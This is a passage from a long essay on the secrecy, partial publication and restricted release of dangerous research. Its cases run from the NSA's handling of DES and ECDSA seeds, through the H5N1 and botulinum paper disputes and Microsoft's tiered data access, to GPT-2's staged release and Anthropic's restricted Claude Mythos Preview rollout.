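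Differential cryptanalysis broke several ciphers. Breaking FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced three years earlier, took about 2,000 chosen messages. DES resisted the attack well. The best version needed 2^47 chosen blocks of text, about a million gigabytes, and Biham and Shamir found that small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM had kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

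| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | December 1997 |
| RSA, or a special case of it | November 1973 | 1977 | December 1997 |
| Public key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994 |

The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis did some good, because people who used DES had a defence against an attack they had never heard of. But NTT's engineers built a cipher that IBM could have told them was weak, and their customers trusted it. The protection was also incomplete. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, which the S-boxes resisted less well. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key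 in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. The critics had been right about the length of the key, which they could check for themselves, but wrong about the S-boxes, where they had to guess.

### Attempts to restrain academics

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing and discussing work on cryptography might break American arms-export law. He wrote as an ordinary member, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee accepted this.

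The letter still had an effect. MIT delayed sending thousands of copies of the RSA paper to *Scientific American* readers who had requested them. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two of his graduate students himself, because a university lawyer had warned that Stanford might not be able to protect the students. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within a couple of months, after a public outcry.

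The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The agency could ask for changes but not demand them. Researchers sent in relatively few papers, and the agency objected to only a handful.

In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers that Xerox had submitted to it for review. The paper was by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Xerox agreed not to publish it, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Gregory Breit's review of physics papers in 1940 had worked partly because the physicists feared Germany more than they minded the delay. But many cryptographers regarded the NSA itself as the adversary, and the agency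 could not explain its concerns without revealing some of what it knew.

### The unexplained seeds

In 2000 the US government adopted a set of standard elliptic curves for digital signatures. An elliptic curve is an equation, and the security of the signatures depends on the numbers in it. The NSA supplied a string called a seed for each curve, and hashing the seed gives a number that determines the curve. Nobody can control the output of a good hash function, so this was supposed to show that the agency had not picked a curve with a hidden flaw.

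However, the NSA did not say where the seeds came from. If one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the agency knew about, it could have hashed seeds until it found one. This seemed more plausible after 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had put a back door in a standard for generating random numbers. Some developers switched to Curve25519, whose designer had explained every choice.

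People who searched for the origin of the seeds followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic announced on 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had found the real origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. This origin makes a back door much less likely, because an agency trying to rig the curves would hardly have needed to take seeds from such an ordinary source.

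The NSA could have prevented most of this suspicion with one sentence of explanation in 2000. Its silence may not have been deliberate, since the employee seems to have misremembered what happened. But outsiders had no way to rule out a plot, and the agency's record gave them reason to assume one.

### Rumours and warnings

By the time of that announcement, the NSA and the AI companies had a bigger secret. According to VandeHei, the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported much faster progress than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They thought they could plausibly break encryption if they devoted enough computing power to it, though they had not yet done so.

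Rumours spread in late November. Aaronson told readers who asked that he had heard them too, though he could not tell which of the more alarming ones to believe. People on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger, and one wanted his university to fire him.

On 30 November Anthropic published its work on lattices, hours after an outsider guessed the paper's title. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The new post-quantum standards rely on certain problems about such grids being hard to solve. They use grids with extra structure to keep the keys short. Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm for structured grids whose running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the grids get larger. Aaronson called it a huge development, although the attack takes too many steps for even a large quantum computer to run in practice. He had long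 wondered why the standards did not use longer keys and less structure.

The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography because he feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (quoted in int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*).

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other government offices, the NSA added that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the call to upgrade. A cryptographer interviewed in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption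 Threat* was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) explains in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came before the rumours and that the agency wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research. The standards body NIST, the successor to the bureau that had commissioned DES, also issued a short statement on 3 December. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, but it did not name any affected algorithm.

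### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI said in their own joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were separate from the lattice work and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

| Question | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Which algorithms |
| What kind of weakness is it? | One in the underlying mathematics, which has always existed | How an attack would work |
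| Who found it? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models | Which models, and whether both companies found the same weakness |
| When? | In "recent months" | Exact dates |
| How serious is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public | How much computing an attack would need |

Outsiders had already begun to work out what the NSA had not disclosed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) analyzed the agency's technical guidance on the day it came out. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not single out RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including Curve25519 and the government's P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the agency had not mentioned any advance in building quantum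 ones.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. This is a good reason not to read much into the list, but there was other evidence, all of it second-hand. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

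"Broken" can mean very different things. The best attack known on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years. If a new method needed only 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still take about 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would take two weeks. The public does not know where in this range the discovery falls, and the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat would be true of many points in it.

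If Valsorda is right, developers who chose Curve25519 because they distrusted the NSA's seeds are no better off. The NSA now faces a different suspicion. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that the algorithms the NSA approved for top-secret use in 2015 include none of those now in doubt. He suspects that the agency knew of the weakness by then, used it for surveillance, and warned the public only when AI could find it. The DES case shows that the NSA can keep such a discovery secret for many years. But an agency that only wanted larger safety margins would have approved the same algorithms. Wang has no direct evidence, and only people with access to classified information can settle the matter.

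### How long others will be kept out

Two companies found weaknesses separately, so the discovery did not depend on one brilliant person or an unusual training method. A third company with a similar model, enough computing power and a reason to look would have a fair chance of doing the same.

It does not show that the secret will soon become public. Anthropic and OpenAI may have found different weaknesses, in which case neither is publicly known to have been found twice. The two companies are also much more alike than two laboratories picked at random, since they hire from the same pool of researchers, work in the same city and had unreleased models. We also don't know how many others have tried and failed. VandeHei's report that Google had made less progress suggests that the work was not equally easy for everyone with a frontier model.

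One can make a rough estimate by asking when other developers will have models as good as the ones that made the discoveries. A source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Like the estimates for open-weight models, that figure is a rough guide to a single unusual skill. A foreign company would need longer if this work took an unusual amount of computing, and less time if its own researchers had already chosen the right problem. A few months to a couple of years seems a reasonable guess, but nobody outside the two companies has the information to make a much better one.

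The warnings may shorten the wait, because foreign laboratories learn from them that there is something to find, and Valsorda has suggested which curves to look at first. The number of people who know more is also growing. Cloudflare has had a briefing, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists. Soghoian understands that cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep quiet. If they talked, they would lose access to the biggest event in their field.

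Some information will need protection long after the companies finish upgrading their systems in 2027. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Upgrading protects new messages but not the copies adversaries have already stored. If an outsider with a stored copy of last year's diplomatic cable or medical record finds the weakness and has the means to exploit it, they could read the contents while they are still sensitive.

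### The dispute over pausing research

The NSA has not published its reasons for asking for a pause, but its main concern is fairly clearly that spies could steal any new attack a company discovers. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal and use the work. The companies guard their own systems, and the government has to trust them to do it well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted part of this argument. Geo News quotes him as calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

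According to the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their research, and the NSA is considering much stricter rules. People in the industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA might see important findings first, and commercial users might face limits on what they can ask a model to do. The reporters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied with the request to pause.

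The NSA is also an awkward choice to receive every discovery first. It protects American systems, but it breaks into foreign ones too, so it may have a use for a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. A public rule on how quickly it had to warn defenders would make the proposal easier to trust.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue for withholding results while continuing to look for them. Before releasing a model, they test what it can do to ciphers, reasoning that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that people can trust a cipher more after it survives repeated attacks. They consulted the government about what to announce and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Their argument is strong for ciphers, because people can replace a weak one if they have time.

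But defenders also have to work without some of the withheld information. An engineer who knew that only 256-bit curves were affected could replace those first and leave RSA systems for later. If he has to suspect every algorithm, he may rush. Soghoian worries about upgrading in a hurry, without years of planning and testing, and cites a recent failure at the US aviation authority as a warning of what can go wrong when networks are changed. Naming the affected algorithms would have reduced this risk, though it would also have told attackers where to look. Since Valsorda published a plausible answer within hours, withholding the names probably did more to confuse defenders than to slow a capable adversary.

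The secrecy also makes the advice to upgrade harder to check. The lattice paper somewhat reassured Valsorda, because it suggested that the companies were examining the post-quantum standards and that this impractical attack was the best they had found. That reasoning works only if the companies publish their best attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that their hidden findings do not affect the standards, and NIST has expressed confidence in the standards, but outsiders have to take both assurances largely on trust.

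Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptographic theory, thinks the dispute confuses how discoveries are disclosed with whether discovery itself should be slowed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to repair a system, and welcomes cooperation with security agencies, but she objects to slowing discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and determined attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has been open about co-founding a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence in the field.

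Soghoian is blunter about borders: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign companies to continue the research that Americans have to stop. One source in the Reuters report said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese developers really are only 90 days behind and are working on the same problems, that delay is a large part of the lead. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

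The history supports Goldwasser on the main point. GCHQ's silence delayed academics by a few years at most, and researchers whom the NSA had tried to restrain built the field whose members now test everyone's ciphers. But differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for about 16 years, a significant delay, when few people outside government were looking for such attacks. Today many more people are looking, with far better tools, so a pause by three American companies is unlikely to delay discovery by others for nearly that long.

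Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft. A company that keeps searching may find an attack years before a rival would, and a spy may then steal it within weeks. The NSA's idea of a small, closely guarded team is a sensible response to that danger, provided the team keeps working and defenders promptly learn what it finds.

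## Partial publication and access for chosen people

The American intelligence officials who wanted a small team to study ciphers still had to get its findings to defenders but not to everyone else. Scientists and companies have often tried to do this by announcing a result, withholding the part that would let a reader use it, and giving that part to people they choose. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat this as a set of choices about what to release, when and to whom. In theory, partial publication warns everyone while giving the method only to responsible people. Biologists who tried it in 2011 found that nobody had a legal way to give those people the method.

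### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 it had caused 615 confirmed human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). Nearly all the patients caught the virus from poultry. It did not pass easily between people, and nobody knew whether it ever could, so the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several laboratories to find out.

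In 2011 two groups showed that the danger was real by making versions of the virus that spread through the air between laboratory mammals. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

On 12 October, copies of both papers began to reach members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, with instructions to destroy them after reading. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first appeared in *Nature*, describes what followed. The board argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. One member, Michael Osterholm, kept saying, "You can't unring a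 bell." Another, Arturo Casadevall, disliked censorship but came to think the work was too easy to repeat.

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but show the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never asked for such a restriction before. In 2005 it reviewed two papers on reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 pandemic and advised full publication. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, now wished it had spent longer on the 2005 decision.

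The board wanted to withhold only the method. It regarded the fact that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals as a valuable warning to health officials. But the argument over withholding the method drew far more attention to the papers than a conference talk in Malta would have. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that a late public dispute about whether to censor a result shows malicious people which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

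### No way to share the details

The editors of both journals agreed to consider leaving out the details, provided that flu researchers and health officials around the world could still get them. In December the government promised to try to set up a secure system for sharing them.

The government had few legal tools. A 1985 policy allowed it to restrict basic research only by classifying the work, which would have shut out many of the foreign officials who needed to watch for the virus. The Department of Health and Human Services had no authority over the journals. Gottron and Shea note that in 2005 the department had tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper.

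Export-control law made selective sharing even harder. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the law exempts basic research only while scientists share the results openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption, and it became illegal to send the details freely to colleagues overseas. The government had to get special licences before foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers, and those experts had to hand their copies back afterwards.

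Redaction also created a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction sounded like a refusal to share. If those countries had stopped sending samples, a natural pandemic would have been harder to spot. Keim said that investigators and the people who would not get the data hated the plan, and that the government hated it because officials "couldn't figure out how to do it".

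### The second vote

In February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting, mostly of flu researchers, which recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers to clarify the risks and benefits, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. When members asked about the system for sharing the details, officials told them the government was still looking for one. Board member Michael Imperiale recalled being told that it "wouldn't be possible" to share with some people and not others. The members therefore believed they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

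NSABB members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides of the argument over Fouchier's paper. The majority thought that the revised paper would not help anyone do harm in the near future, that it could help health officials track the virus, and that censorship might damage international cooperation. The minority thought that the paper would immediately help someone who wanted to do harm. They also doubted that health officials could use it soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous new strain before it spread.

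The two groups had read the same paper and questioned its author, but still disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because part of the evidence came from unpublished data and a classified briefing. Osterholm complained in a leaked letter that the organisers had arranged one-sided presentations. Another dissenter, the microbiologist David Relman, said he had not had time to assess the new data. The NIH had paid for the experiments, and many members also depended on it for their own research money. Imperiale admitted that this had crossed his mind, but said he had voted with his conscience.

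The vote is therefore weak evidence that full publication was safe. Keim and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access if it had been available.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier apply for an export permit before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that he had received the permit in late April. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, nine months after his talk in Malta and seven months after the board's first recommendation.

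Those seven months did little for defenders, because most of the people who were supposed to receive the details never got them. The delay did give governments time to think. On the first day of the March meeting, the US government announced that its agencies would screen the research they funded for such dangers, so that the next argument might start before an experiment rather than just before publication. That November, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) suggested that flu research might need restricted publication if it threatened substantial harm, the harm could come soon, existing treatments or vaccines would be inadequate, and misusing it would take little extra knowledge or skill. The report left the design of a sharing system to later discussion.

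### The botulinum paper

The next test involved botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had identified seven types, the last in 1970, and doctors had an antitoxin for each. While investigating a sick baby, researchers at California's public health department found what looked like an eighth type, and the antitoxin they tried did not stop it.

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their findings in October 2013. The journal normally required authors to deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but it waived the rule so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. Unlike the flu researchers, the Californians had proposed the restriction themselves, after consulting several government agencies.

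Fouchier asked why the Californians had published anything. If the danger was so serious, he argued, they could have waited for an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, told the journalist Helen Branswell that it was important to let other scientists know. That makes sense if those scientists can then help, but the Californians also withheld the bacterial strain, so other laboratories could neither check the claim nor start work on a treatment.

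KRCU Public Radio's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), an NPR report, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the strain. When its scientists tested the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile, it worked. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, said her guess was that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker.

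Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration heard about the early CDC results privately and published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the original papers. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published their full evidence the following June. The journal had originally planned to wait for an antitoxin before publishing the sequence, but CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, points out that when the sequence appeared, no scientific paper had yet shown that the antitoxin worked.

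Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about a hazard can make it harder to find out how big the hazard is. Secrecy had delayed the discovery of the mistake about the toxin, much as it had kept chemists from showing that Boyle's mercury made no gold. The Californians couldn't have known in advance that they were wrong, and if they had been right, publishing the sequence could have been disastrous. They could have avoided most of the harm by sending the strain to the CDC sooner.

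In a commentary, Keim praised the team for taking the danger seriously and the journal for warning people without printing the sequence. But he thought the team could have given the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publishing, and could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence from scratch. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the owner must release it. Either rule would make it harder for a scientist to use public safety as an excuse for keeping rivals away.

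### A system that was ready in time

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, researchers at Microsoft found in computer tests that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that the screening missed.

They borrowed their response from computer security. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and government officials to improve the screening software. They delayed publication until companies around the world had adopted the improvements, and *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025.

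The study's data and code could still help someone look for gaps in the screening. The government agencies and experts whom Microsoft consulted disagreed about whether to publish everything. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company compromised by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. A researcher requesting access must state their name, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews the request, and a successful applicant signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

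IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally approved a tiered system before.

The arrangement meets several of Keim's requests. A third party holds the data, and the arrangement includes a way to end the secrecy, though no fixed date. Microsoft had an easier job than the US government in 2012. It set up the system before publication, when nobody was waiting for the details, and the most urgent users, the DNA companies, already had their fix. Flu surveillance would have required giving the details quickly to officials in dozens of countries, some of which distrusted the United States.

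A committee can check who applicants are and where they work more easily than what they intend. It may also favour well-known institutions over a capable scientist at a small university in a poor country. IBBIS could address some of these doubts by regularly publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses, and why. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes extending the approach to software through tiered access to biological AI tools.

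### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, an approach called staged release, in which outsiders get stronger versions over time.

| Month in 2019 | Number of weights | What else OpenAI released |
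|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples from larger versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing models with other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | An improved detector |

OpenAI planned to use the time between stages to study risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It also chose four research groups to study the full GPT-2 model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

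By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, was an undergraduate in Munich who said he had no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release a full-size version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and others, Leahy decided not to release the model.

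Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead and released their own version in late August. It had 1.5 billion weights, and they had trained it with an estimated $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argues that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. They wanted to show that it wasn't. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that a delay of several months seemed excessive, since researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

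The students also had to rebuild the training data, and people kept using their version after the dispute ended. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports nearly 500,000 downloads a month.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). By then other developers had published larger models, so holding back the last version would have achieved little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It also had some evidence that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. When Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the medium version scored 6.07, the next one 6.72 and the largest 6.91.

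OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its defences were not ready. Its best detector caught about 95% of text from the full model, and OpenAI had said that a practical system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. When machine-written posts are rare, even a detector that is 95% accurate produces mostly false alarms. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are genuine.

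The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because anyone who wanted a model of this size could download the students' version from August. GPT-2 looks harmless now. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy made it possible to train the smallest version from scratch for about $20. Machine-written spam and propaganda did become common, roughly as OpenAI predicted, but OpenAI was wrong about which model would make them a serious problem. People make them with much stronger models than GPT-2.

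Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and would have to create some if none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the careful release but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. By 2024 Clark had become more cautious. In a retrospective quoted by Willison (2024), he warned against basing policy on imagined risks whose severity nobody can judge, and added that governments rarely give back powers they have gained.

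### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded, faced a less speculative danger in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major web browser and operating system. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the company argued that attackers could exploit the model if it were widely available.

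Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It called this Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

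Everyone else had to wait, including most software companies and independent security researchers. The restriction was less unfair because a few organisations maintain the software that billions of people use. Somebody with an iPhone benefits when Apple fixes a flaw, even without access to the model. But a hospital or a water company that relies on old, specialised software gets little from Apple's repairs. All eleven named partners were American, and several, including Amazon and Google, had invested in Anthropic. They were sensible choices for protecting the internet, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to please them.

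Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Cloudflare used the model on its own critical systems. On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

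The total doesn't measure how much the model contributed, because the partners were also looking harder than usual and an ordinary frontier model might have found many of the same flaws.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June. The partners had a 63-day head start with Mythos Preview, and the organisations invited on 2 June had a week at most. The public version had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic was now restricting access to its strongest abilities by request instead of by user.

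Such safeguards effectively lengthen the head start, because a criminal who asks Fable 5 for an attack should get less help than a Glasswing partner got from Mythos Preview. But a defender's request to test a system can look the same as an attacker's request, so strict safeguards also hold back defenders outside the chosen organisations, and loosening them gives attackers the help the company meant to withhold. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for its own reasons, and customers got it back on 1 July.

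### Whether defenders used the head start

Defenders used it well to find flaws but much less well to fix them. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the slow part of the work had once been finding flaws and was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

By early November, only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger had a known patch. That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Anthropic may not hear about every patch. Google and Apple probably repaired their own products faster than volunteers repaired open-source projects, because they have large security teams and can send updates to their users automatically. But those companies also build on open-source software, and an attacker may need only one missed flaw.

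A patch also doesn't end the danger immediately, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. A maintainer who rushes out hundreds of patches may therefore expose users who update slowly, but waiting leaves all users exposed to anyone who finds the same flaws.

Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview private for longer, but this would have helped only if maintainers had used the extra months to write patches. Many of them are volunteers, and with access to a powerful model they find more problems but have no more time to fix them. Paying engineers to fix those problems might have done more good than inviting another 150 organisations to find more. The Microsoft researchers had a much smaller job, with one kind of weakness and a limited number of DNA companies, so they could wait until the fix was widely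 in use before making the weakness public.

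## What a written recipe leaves out

The panel that argued over the bird flu papers had to guess what a hostile reader could do with them. Written instructions are often less useful than they look, because practitioners also rely on tacit knowledge, which they learned through practice or from one another and never wrote down. Shapin connects this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who was writing while American officials were deciding how to protect the atomic bomb. Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and held that nobody can derive a skill from facts alone.

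### Copying a laser

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other laboratories had been trying and failing to build. The Canadians had run their first one two years earlier, but it had been classified. The project was small, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and began interviewing their staff in the summer of 1971. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read by then. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it.

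Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows that you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

Other gaps arose because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. Collins gave an example in an interview with *Physics Today*. The laser needed a short wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, but those who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show wire length.

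Instructions could also make an unimportant detail look essential. The equations for one version suggested that its electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one British laboratory could not manage. Another shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked. Collins thought that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

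Collins accepted that a good laboratory working from publications might reinvent the laser. But a lack of tacit knowledge can delay people for much longer than it did with the laser. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. One missing skill was greasing the fine fibre that held up the sapphire. According to an editorial in *Nature*, the failures to repeat the result caused mistrust between the groups.

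### Designing a bomb and making one

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons in California, began testing how far a country could get towards an atomic bomb without secret information. It hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

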